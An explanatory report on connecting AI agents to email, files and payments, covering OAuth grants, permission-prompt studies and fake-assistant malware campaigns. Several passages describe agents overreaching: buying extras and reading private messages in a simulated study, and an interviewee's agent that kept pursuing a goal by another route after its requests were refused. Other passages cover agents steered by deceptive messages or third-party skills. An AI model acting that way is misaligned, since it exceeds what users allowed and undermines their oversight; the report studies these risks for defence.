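# Giving AI agents access to personal accounts, and the security risks

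## How people connect AI agents to their accounts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. Since late 2025, millions of people have set up agents, and many let them into email, calendars, files and shopping accounts, where the agents read, write, book and buy in the account holder's name. This access makes an agent useful, but it also means that anyone who can steer the agent, or steal the digital keys it uses, can use the same accounts. An agent can also do damage by mistake, without any attacker involved.

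### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes a prompt and returns text, and the person decides what to do with it. Agents use the same kind of language model, but they "run in a loop" (Sataua, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, 2026). Roughly, the software around the model gives it the user's request and a list of tools, which are functions that other software can carry out, such as searching the mailbox, opening a web page or sending a message. The model writes a call to one of these tools. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then either makes another call or stops. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names three abilities that this arrangement needs: planning (breaking a task into steps and revising them), tool use, and memory, usually files or a database that persist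 between sessions. Memory lets an agent work on something for days, and it also means that a remark from last month can affect what the agent does today.

Without tools, an AI agent is just a chatbot that can't act on anything. Each account a person connects adds tools, so how much the agent can help or harm its user depends heavily on what the user has connected, and less on the model than one might expect.

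People connect agents to many kinds of accounts and devices. Early users of OpenClaw, the program that made personal agents popular, had it send email, summarise their inboxes, manage calendars and book flights, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. Some people connect household equipment such as lights and speakers. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) lists Gmail and Outlook, Google Drive and SharePoint for files, Slack and Teams for messages, and GitHub for code among the services ChatGPT can connect to. More recently, agents have become able to make payments. Meta's agent, Muse, can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, and OpenAI's Wallet lets US subscribers complete purchases inside ChatGPT once they approve them.

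### OpenClaw, Muse and dots

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. It began as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages and was at one point called Clawdbot. Users install the free, open-source program on their own computer, connect it to a language model, and talk to it through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app. It keeps running in the background and periodically checks for things to do. United Nations University's *the lobster in the machine* (2026) describes it reading files, browsing the web, sending emails and running commands "all while you sleep".

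It is hard to say how many people use OpenClaw. Steinberger, in *Introducing OpenClaw*, reported more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and two million visitors in a single week. A later post displayed on OpenClaw's own website puts the count above 346,000 stars and calls the project the most-starred software on GitHub. But a star is a bookmark that takes one click to add, and many people who star a project never install it, so these numbers measure interest, mostly among programmers, rather than how many copies are running.

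Meta's Muse is an agent for people who would never install a server. It launched on 8 September 2026, first in the United States. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and the user texts it in the Muse app or WhatsApp. Meta says that Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate on a user's behalf, and that it keeps working on longer tasks after the user closes the app. The basic version is free, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* lists the two subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month.

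The available usage figures for Muse count different things. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports three estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower: 10.2 million US downloads, 30% seven-day retention, and 39% of Meta's October advertising spent on Muse. A good part of those downloads may therefore have come from people whom the advertising made curious. Internal Meta data from a few weeks after the launch give lower counts, with more than 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million using it in some way, according to The Information's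 *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

The weekly count is probably the best guide to how many people actually use an agent, but none of these figures shows how many have connected a mailbox or any other account. The closest evidence is a remark Zuckerberg made on the earnings call, reported in 财联社's *Meta财报带来惊喜* (2026). He said that shopping was the most common use of Muse and that over a quarter of users had bought something through it, spending more than $200 on average. If that share refers to everyone who had set up an account, some 2.5 million people had let an agent spend their money within six weeks of being able to.

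OpenAI followed with dots, launched on 29 September 2026, which *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything". A dot lives inside ChatGPT and has its own computer in the cloud. Voorhees, who tried one for *OpenAI's Dots* (2026), found that his dot began with access only to that computer and asked for more as his tasks required it. At first only Pro subscribers could have one. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, and *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they are now on by default for organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise. In little more than a year, the personal agent went from something a hobbyist ran on a spare machine to a standard feature of the most popular chatbot.

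### What people gain

Connecting accounts is most clearly useful for tasks that involve several of them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a television that the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. The dot notices the new price, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. A chatbot could explain price matching, but the user would still have to remember the purchase, find the receipt in their mail, happen to check the price again and fill in the form, which most people won't do. Meta gives similar examples, such as selling a car for more, getting a bill lowered and turning a saved recipe video into a shopping list.

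These claims come from companies describing their own products, and neither company says how much a typical user saves. There is little independent testimony, but it is fairly positive. Federico Viticci, who edits the technology site MacStories, called an agent on his home server "the most fun and productive experience" he had had with AI in a while. Voorhees used his dot more and more in the days after he set it up, despite its rough edges. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Sataua that agents are "unprecedentedly useful" while explaining their risks. But Sensor Tower's retention figure suggests that a large majority of those who tried Muse had stopped using it within a week. That is not unusual for a free app, and Zuckerberg has said that retention improves the longer people use it.

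Connecting an agent to an account can also improve safety. When Muse pays through Link, the buyer gets two protections they wouldn't have if they typed their card number into an unfamiliar shop's website. Link generates a card number that works only once, so the shop never gets the real one, and it covers eligible purchases that are lost or damaged.

### The OAuth grant, step by step

Users can give an agent access to an account in three ways. They can approve a formal request through the service, let the agent control a browser that is already logged in, or install the agent on a computer where the accounts are already open. The formal request is the most complex method and gives the user the most control.

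People connect AI agents to their accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets a service give another program access to a user's account without sharing the password. Before OAuth, a website that wanted to import someone's contacts would often ask for their email password. This gave the website access to the entire account, and the user could revoke that access only by changing the password. With OAuth, the service issues a separate key that covers only part of the account, and it can cancel that key without changing the password. A grant is both the act of giving the agent access and the permission that results. Its scope is the part of the account and the kinds of action it covers.

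Suppose a user wants an agent to work with their Gmail. The company behind the agent has already registered with Google and received an identifier for its program. From there:

1. The user presses a "connect" button, or gives the agent a task that needs mail and gets a request for access in reply.
2. The agent's software sends the user's browser to a page on Google's own site. The request carries the program's identifier, the scopes it is asking for, a return address, and a scrambled version of a random secret that the software has just generated.
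3. The user signs in to Google, if they haven't already, and Google shows a consent screen. It names the program and lists the scopes in everyday language.
4. If the user approves, Google sends the browser back to the return address with a code that is good for a few minutes and for one use.
5. The agent's software sends this code straight to Google, this time with the secret in unscrambled form. Google checks that the two versions match. (An eavesdropper who picked up the code on its way through the browser could not redeem it, for want of the secret.)
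6. Google replies with an access token and usually a refresh token.

A token is a long string of characters that works as a digital key. The agent's software attaches the access token to every request, and Gmail fulfills the request if the token is valid and its scope covers it. The agent's company never receives the password. OpenAI states that ChatGPT "never sees passwords" and that its systems keep tokens out of the text the model reads, which makes it harder for a deceptive message to get the model to reveal them.

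Access tokens are short-lived, and Google's last about an hour. When one expires, the agent's software uses a refresh token to get a new one without asking the user again. OpenAI stores the refresh token in encrypted form, creates an access token when a task needs one, and discards that access token almost immediately afterwards. Some services also replace the refresh token each time it is used, so that old copies stop working. The user consents once and the access renews itself, often until someone revokes it. An agent that reads a person's email in June may be relying on consent given in January. Since whoever holds a token can usually use it, the security of the account depends heavily on where companies store these tokens.

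For work accounts, an administrator has to make the app available before each employee goes through the consent screen for their own account. For some file stores, OpenAI lets the administrator instead authorise the connection once for the entire organisation, without individual employees seeing a consent screen. ChatGPT then copies the file store's contents and permissions, so employees should see only what they could already open.

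### One mailbox, three scopes

A small task shows how much the choice of scope matters. A user asks the agent to summarise the week's mail and pick out what needs an answer. The agent searches for messages from the last seven days, finds perhaps 150, opens them and writes its summary. It only needs to read mail to do this. Gmail offers programs about a dozen scopes, and three of them are useful to compare.

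| What the agent could do | Read-only | Send | Full mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the week's mail | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open any older message or attachment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Send mail from the user's address | No | Yes | Yes |
| Move messages to the bin | No | No | Yes |
| Delete messages for good | No | No | Yes |

Read-only access is enough for the task, so it is the right choice under the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should get only the access its task needs. But the user asked about one week, and the scope covers every message in the mailbox, however old, including bank statements, letters from the doctor, and password-reset links from other services. Gmail has no scope that covers only the last seven days or excludes correspondence with a lawyer. The agent can't send any of this out by email, but if it also has a web browser or a second connected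 account, it can send out what it has read that way.

The send scope is no use for a summary, since it doesn't let the agent open messages. The table includes it to show that reading and sending are separate permissions, and that the one that looks smaller on a consent screen can be the more serious. An agent with only the send scope could email anyone from the user's real address without having read any of their mail. An agent with the full-mailbox scope can read and send, so it can reply to a thread in a way that fits the earlier messages, then permanently delete the thread. Gmail also has an intermediate scope that allows reading, sending and moving messages to the bin, but not permanent deletion.

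Developers may request access to a full mailbox just to write summaries, largely for convenience. A user who wants a summary today may want replies drafted next week, and requesting broad access at the start avoids sending them through the consent screen twice. Some agents therefore offer finer choices of their own. Meta lets people decide whether Muse can only read their mail or also send it, and Axios reports that users can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time.

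Gmail itself enforces a token's scope and would refuse a request to send email under a read-only token even if the agent's software had gone badly wrong. Gmail has no scope for a single transaction, so Meta's software presumably enforces any limit that narrow, and the limit is only as reliable as that software.

### Logged-in browsers and installed software

Many websites don't offer OAuth access for the task a person wants done. A restaurant's booking page or a small shop, for example, may have only a login form. Agents use these sites through a browser, as a person would.

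When someone logs in to a website, the site leaves a small file called a session cookie in the browser. The browser sends the cookie back with every later request, so the person doesn't have to type their password on each page. An agent that controls the browser can use the same cookie. OpenClaw can work in a browser on the user's own machine where sessions are already open, and Jin and colleagues count exposure of these logged-in sessions among its main risks. Muse has its own browser in Meta's cloud, which the user can watch. The user types a password into it, and Meta's system stores the password so that Muse can use it without seeing it. In December, OpenAI similarly let Dots sign in to websites with logins from a password manager, as Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026).

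This route has no consent screen and no scopes. If a site lets customers read their order history, change their delivery address and close their account, the agent can do all of that too, unless the site asks for the password again before the more serious steps. The agent's maker has to set any narrower limits.

An agent installed on the user's computer gets even broader access, because a computer usually gives a program the rights of the person who starts it. If that person can open the tax folder, so can the program, and if the mail application is logged in, the program may be able to operate that too. Someone who installs OpenClaw on their everyday laptop has in effect connected their files and every account open there, without approving each one. Modern operating systems do ask before a program reads certain folders or controls other applications, and some users run the agent on a separate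 computer to limit its access. Users can also connect cloud agents to their computers. A dot can't access the user's machine at first, but Voorhees gave his access to his Mac with a few clicks, after which it could use the Mac's files and apps alongside its own cloud computer. The ChatGPT app must be open on the Mac, and the dot can connect to only one Mac at a time.

Most agents connect in more than one way. For a single task, an agent may read mail with a token, book a table through a browser and tidy a folder on a Mac. A person who wants to know what their agent can reach therefore has to look in several places, because Google's list of connected apps will show the mail access but not the browser or folder access.

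### Connectors, MCP and add-ons

A token gives an agent access to an account, but the model also needs tools it can call. A connector maintains the agent's connection to one outside service and presents that service to the model as a set of tools. A mail connector might offer separate tools for searching, opening and sending messages. A connector can offer less than the token allows. For example, a company may hold a token that covers sending but leave the sending tool switched off. OpenAI sorts each app's tools into read actions and write actions, and administrators of company accounts can enable either group or choose actions individually. When they enable a whole group, ChatGPT also selects a setting that switches on any new actions of that kind the app gains later, so the agent may gain abilities that nobody decided to give it.

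Developers used to write a new connector for each pairing of agent and service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in late 2024, replaced much of that work with a common standard. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. The agent's software requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the details the tool needs, such as a recipient and a subject line. The software adds this list to the model's input, and the model chooses which tools to use. If the tools give access to a private account, the server can require an OAuth grant first, with much the same steps as for Gmail.

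Anyone can run an MCP server, and many people do. This openness is a large part of the appeal, but it also means the user's data may pass through a party that neither the user nor the agent's maker knows much about. OpenAI screens calls to these servers and blocks domains it knows to be malicious, but says it does not vet custom servers. It advises organisations to treat anything they send to a custom server as shared with an outsider.

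Add-ons are third-party extensions to a genuine agent, and they include MCP servers and skills. A skill is mostly a file of written instructions for a job, such as preparing an expense report, and sometimes includes code. Plugins bundle skills, connectors and server settings so that a user can install them together. OpenAI stresses that installing a plugin doesn't by itself grant access to outside systems, because each service inside it still needs its own grant. This is true of access tokens, but a skill needs no grant of its own to change what the agent does with access it already has. On OpenClaw, where the agent may already have full access to the computer, Jin and colleagues warn that a stranger's skill can bring outside logic into both the agent's reasoning and its actions.

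### Why the agent looks like the user

Through all these routes, the agent acts with the user's permissions. This is reassuring in one respect, because the agent can't exceed those permissions. If a colleague has shared a file with the user for viewing only, the agent can't edit it either. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* confirms that the connected account's permissions limit what an app can reach.

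Services can't easily tell an agent's actions from the user's. When a request arrives with a token, Gmail checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the request. The request looks the same whether the user asked for it, the model misread the task, or a line in a stranger's email set it off. An OAuth token does belong to a particular program, so Google can tell that a request came through ChatGPT, and the user can cut off that program alone. That distinction is lost when the agent uses a logged-in browser. Some sites try to recognise automated visitors by their behaviour, and they hold the account holder responsible when they succeed. Axios reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

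The people an agent contacts have less information than the service does. An agent's emails come from the user's address. When the man in Sataua's headline let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace, the messages came from his own account, and the buyer had no reason to think anyone else was writing them.

Online services detect intruders by signs such as wrong passwords, logins from unfamiliar countries, and new devices. An agent with valid authorization triggers few of these checks, no matter who is controlling it. Much of the account's security therefore depends on what the user agreed to when connecting the agent, and how carefully they read the consent screen.

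## How people decide what to allow

People decide what an agent may do at two points. When they connect an account, they approve a set of scopes on the consent screen, usually once. While the agent works, its software may show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or deny one action before the agent takes it. Most of the research is about approval prompts. There is less evidence on what people choose to connect, and it comes mainly from surveys and experiments with imaginary assistants.

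### What people say they would share

*US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 US adults by the fraud-prevention company SEON. In the survey, 68% said they used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task, yet 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their card even for a purchase they had requested. EY's *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026) reports much lower use, with 16% of respondents across 23 markets having used AI that acts on their behalf in the previous six months. The countries and dates differ, but I suspect much of the gap comes from people calling any chatbot an agent.

 

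People's stated reluctance is also a weak guide to what they do. In a YouGov poll, only 28% of Americans said they would definitely or probably let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight, and that was among the most accepted tasks. But Zuckerberg said that over a quarter of Muse's users had bought something through it within weeks. Those users chose to try an agent, so they are probably more willing than most people. None of these surveys measures how often people back out at a consent screen.

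Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the actual decision in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They recruited 205 US adults to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a calendar, an email account or a bank, and could choose to share always, share once, refuse once or refuse always. In five questions, the researchers added data the task didn't need.

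Participants chose "always share" about a third of the time, ranging from 56% for entertainment to 22% for finance. For banking tools, they allowed about three quarters of requests, answering "always" to 25% and "once" to another 51%. No participant decided correctly on every type of data, and sharing too much was far more common than sharing too little. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. When they recognised it as unnecessary, they refused 62.5% of the time. Much of the problem is therefore that people don't know what a task needs, though they also shared plenty of data they had correctly judged unnecessary. These participants had just answered questions about their privacy concerns, and every permission question carried a warning, so someone hurrying through a real consent screen probably takes less care.

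### Yan's simulated day

An agent with the right access can still overreach, which means taking an action beyond what the user's task called for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people catch overreach under three permission designs.

The August 2026 experiment had 113 participants with no professional software background. Each supervised a scripted assistant through one simulated day, with email and calendar in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon, and tidying up in the evening. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass.

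One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model had checked each action against the task in advance, and it let eight actions run and referred ten to the user. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up travel times, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

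| | Approving every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules produced the worst results, which is surprising because rules are meant to let people decide calmly and in advance. Most of the required actions went ahead in all three groups, so the better results didn't come from people refusing everything.

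### Where the standing rules failed

The 35 people in the rules group wrote 140 rules. They chose "ask" for 114, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only 10. The assistant attempted 245 overreach actions in this group (seven for each person). The "never" rules blocked 31 of these and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The users were prompted about the remaining 199 and approved 133. In total, 148 of the 245 actions went ahead, and users had explicitly approved nine in ten of those.

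The rules themselves therefore did little damage. If this group had refused prompts as often as the people who approved every action, it would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than either of the other groups. What hurt it was how readily its members said yes:

| Share of prompts approved | Approving every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
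| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column covers only people who had chosen "ask", so it leaves out the strictest people, who had chosen "never". This can't explain the gap. If every "never" counts as a refusal and every "allow" as an approval, 60% of the overreach still went through, compared with 40% among people who had to approve each action. Yan's data don't show why. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt that the assistant was already under control and treated the prompts as a formality.

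Private information is the clearest case, because every action in that category was overreach and a "never" rule would have blocked all of it with no downside for the user. Participants couldn't know this when they wrote their rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". Of those 23, 17 then let the assistant read their private messages. People's approvals also didn't always match their earlier preferences. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked participants how an assistant should handle similar actions. In 56 cases, someone had answered "never" and later received a prompt for the matching action, and they approved 24 of those prompts.

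The same weakness appeared in the model-review group. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the users, who still approved 46% of them. Blocking everything the model referred would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 required actions, including the ride to the airport.

Not every approval was a mistake. Yan counts any action the task didn't call for as overreach, and some participants may have been glad to have the travel insurance. Hardly anyone objected to the call to the airport, but without it the approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, which changes the comparison little.

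The experiment has more serious limits. It was a scripted simulation that took about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at stake. The four categories were coarse, so someone who wanted the ride but not the lounge pass had good reason to choose "ask". After the first 100 submissions, Yan recruited more people for the rules group alone, so 19 of its 35 members were not randomly assigned. Among the 94 participants from the original randomised sample, the rules group still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, but the rules group had only 16 members. The difference between rules and approving every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between rules and model review did not. There is therefore fairly good evidence that rules did worse than individual approval, but only weak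 evidence that they did worse than model review.

### How software practitioners decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents at work, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Most of the interviewees used coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which edit files and run commands on the user's computer.

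The survey respondents cared most about the scope of access. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 81% were more willing when the access had clear boundaries. Two thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Email is one of the first things people connect to a personal agent, so either practitioners are unusually cautious or they answered with their coding agents in mind.

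They also cared whether they could undo an action, and 69% were less likely to allow deletion. One interviewee preferred to do any deleting personally and kept backups in case of mistakes. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should state whether an action is reversible. This would help with personal accounts too, where moving a message to the bin and deleting it for good can look much the same in a prompt.

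Trust made people more permissive. Fifty-seven percent were more willing to approve requests from a tool or vendor they trusted, and 32% watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. This is sensible when the risk is ordinary mistakes, but after months of good work on routine mail, the user still knows little about how the agent will handle a message written to deceive it.

Fewer than half (48%) said they read permission requests carefully. A third skimmed them, a fifth approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent. Another had refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued in a different way. Denying a request may therefore stop one action without stopping the agent from pursuing the same goal.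 The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent's new approach respected the refusals.

All of this is self-reported, and people tend to overstate how careful they are about security, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. The researchers also recruited partly through their own contacts and social media.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to prompts after seeing many of them. Usage data are consistent with it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and should be approved. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which is more telling because it shows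 they can say no when the question is about the direction of their own work.

Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

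Anthropic published these results to justify making automated review the default. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, so real users may well be more careful than the 13.6% figure suggests. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although paid testers may also get bored faster than real users.

Many people eventually turn approval prompts off. New users automatically approve about 20% of sessions, and experienced users grant more freedom, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study of Claude Code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a prompt might show a short, routine-looking command that runs a script whose contents the user never sees.

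Companies are responding by asking users for approval less often. In late October, Anthropic began making automated review the default for new sessions in most Claude apps, beyond its coding tool. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, and warned that it does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

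### Whether more prompts mean more control

In Yan's experiment, the people who saw the most prompts blocked the most overreach. They stopped 142 of 238 unwanted actions that would otherwise have run, and needed less than two and a half minutes for the whole day. Prompts also don't require users to foresee problems. Few people would think to write a rule against posting their travel plans, but many will object when a prompt shows them the post.

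Seven of only 18 prompts concerned overreach, and someone who sees a bad request every few minutes has reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one in an entire session, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones, and most missed it. The two experiments also differed in wording and in the kind of action, so the comparison is rough, but everyday use is probably closer to Anthropic's conditions.

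People's decisions also depend on what the permission prompt shows them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

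Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about harmful requests. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. Participants approved 24.2% with a fourth version, which arranged the same facts around the consequence of the action, but that last improvement could be due to chance. With the fuller prompts, participants also turned down slightly more legitimate requests and took about twice as long to answer as with the conventional one, so an agent that showed these prompts for every action would soon exhaust its user.

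Users can't easily tell when their oversight is failing. Yan's participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's work. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people, found that lapses in oversight often happen without the user noticing.

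More permission prompts give people more control only if the prompts are still few enough to read and clear enough to judge. Yan suggests using narrower rules to limit the number of prompts. After several approvals for the same recipient, for example, the software could offer to allow messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, it could show a short countdown that lets the user cancel. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of a real preference. The same caution applies to the permission assistant that Wu and colleagues built. It predicted participants' choices with 85% accuracy, but those choices included a good deal of oversharing, which an assistant that learns from them will tend to repeat.

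A narrow permission, such as read-only access to a mailbox, avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on the user paying attention later in the day.

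## Fake assistants and deceptive requests for access

A narrow permission protects an account only if the program that receives it is what the user thinks it is. A fake assistant is an app, website or browser extension made to look like a known AI product. The attacker needs only the name of a product like Claude or ChatGPT, not a flaw in it, because people expect AI products to ask them to sign in, install software and connect accounts.

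What the attacker gets is a password or login code, malware on the person's computer, or a real grant. Consent phishing means getting a grant by tricking someone into approving a real access request from a harmful program. Each outcome needs a different remedy:

| | What the person thinks they are doing | What the attacker gets | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password or code | Signing in to a familiar account | A way to sign in as that person | A new password, and signing out every device |
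| Malware | Installing an assistant or passing a security check | Saved passwords, files and open sessions, sometimes control of the computer | Cleaning the computer, then changing passwords and ending sessions from another device |
| Consent phishing | Connecting a useful app | A valid token for the scopes on the consent screen | Removing the app in the account's settings |

### How people reach the fake

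Many victims were looking for the real product. In a typical case from Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware*, a review of a year of incidents the security company handled, someone searches for an AI coding tool and lands on a copied site, often through an advert or a manipulated search result. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* covers one group that bought Google adverts from April to June 2026. Its fake download pages imitated Claude, Perplexity and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, among others. The group used 92 addresses on a free hosting service and replaced them quickly as defenders responded.

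Fakes can also rank high in search results without advertising. On 24 April 2026, within hours of the Chinese company DeepSeek previewing its V4 model, someone built a fake V4 project page on GitHub in about 45 minutes. According to Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026), the page had the real logo and real benchmark results, and the first download Microsoft saw came about four hours later. DeepSeek had no official V4 page on GitHub, so the fake had little competition. Four days later it was Bing's top result for one obvious search, above the official download page, and on Google the fake and two copies of it held three of the top four places. The malware it distributed also circulated under the names of GPT-5.5, Claude Code and several other products, so its distributors seem to change the label to match whatever people are currently searching for.

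Some people reach fake AI sites by mistyping an address. *186 Fake AI Domains Redirect Users to ClickFix Lures* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Island, a company that sells a browser for businesses, found 186 domains resembling the names of 27 AI brands. Island's researchers found that these domains led visitors to a fake verification page, a "security check" that installs browser-hijacking malware, or Chrome extensions that take over searches. Some of the domains date from July 2023. Part of the scheme relies on parked domains, which have no website of their own and earn money by passing visitors to advertisers. Krebs on Security (2025) had already reported a study in which the vast majority of parked domains sent visitors to scams or malware.

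Island counted the addresses the scheme used, but not the people who visited them. The same redirection code also served lookalikes of banks and insurers, so the people behind the scheme were probably imitating other companies before they added AI names.

### Pages on the real Claude and ChatGPT sites

AI companies let users publish things they have made with a chatbot, and attackers use this to post harmful instructions and download links on the companies' real sites. The common advice to check a page's address before trusting it doesn't help in these cases.

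Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes a July 2026 campaign that used a Claude artifact, a small web page that Claude generates and a user can publish on claude.ai. People who searched Bing for Claude's desktop app arrived at an artifact made to look like the official download page, with a button that led to malware. Huntress, which monitors customers' computers for intrusions, linked the campaign to more than 29 organisations. Anthropic displays a notice on every artifact that its content comes from a user and is unverified, but many people evidently missed or misunderstood it.

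According to Securonix's *FakeAgent*, the artifact had 7,100 page views before Anthropic removed it. Neither that figure nor Huntress's count of 29 organisations is a good measure of the total harm. The views would include repeat visits and people who left without downloading anything, while Huntress could count only the organisations it had some visibility into.

The group that Trend Micro followed moved to claude.ai in May. It published conversations that looked like technical support guides, then bought adverts that linked directly to them. Trend Micro found at least 45 such conversations in the first wave and 61 in the next. In its summary, Trend Micro reports more than 2,000 victims, but its detailed figures measure traffic. The six waves total 2,530 hits, and Taiwan's 772 hits match the 30.5% share that Trend Micro gives for that country. Some of those visitors surely ran the malware,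 but the figures don't show how many. Anthropic banned the accounts and disabled the conversations after Trend Micro reported them.

Attackers have also used pages on ChatGPT's own site to spread malware. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), an Azerbaijani government notice, describes a shared page on chatgpt.com that imitated an outage message and offered a desktop app instead. In late September, Huntress found attackers using a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that any user can set up with their own instructions and share. According to *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Zorz, 2026), a person searched Google for ChatGPT and clicked a sponsored result, which opened the custom GPT on OpenAI's site. It replied to every message that the service was unavailable and linked to a backup page. That page, hosted by Google, imitated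 a routine check for human visitors and led them to install a remote access trojan (RAT), which is malware that lets someone else control the computer.

*A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the custom GPT on 25 September, but researchers found another one two days later. Huntress had dealt with at least 40 incidents involving the Google-hosted page, but could confirm that a custom GPT was the starting point in only two. The figure of 40 therefore covers the wider campaign, and the number of incidents that began on ChatGPT's site could be two or more.

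### Commands that people run themselves

In most of these campaigns, people install the malware themselves, through a technique called ClickFix. A web page shows a problem, such as a failed security check, and offers a fix. A button copies a command, and the page gives instructions for pasting it into a window that runs typed commands. The command downloads and starts the malware. The attacker doesn't need a software flaw, because the user runs the command. The download also happens outside the browser, so the browser's usual warning about dangerous downloads may never appear.

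Sophos uses the name InstallFix for a variant in which the page is an installation guide instead of an error message. It suits AI products particularly well because developers really do install many of them by pasting a command. In Hackread's *Fake ChatGPT Desktop App Ads Used to Push Password-Stealing Malware*, researchers at the security firm Push Security argue that AI tools have made pasting commands normal for people who can't tell a legitimate command from a harmful one. Experience may not help much either, because developers are used to pasting commands and the ones in these campaigns are often scrambled to hide what they do.

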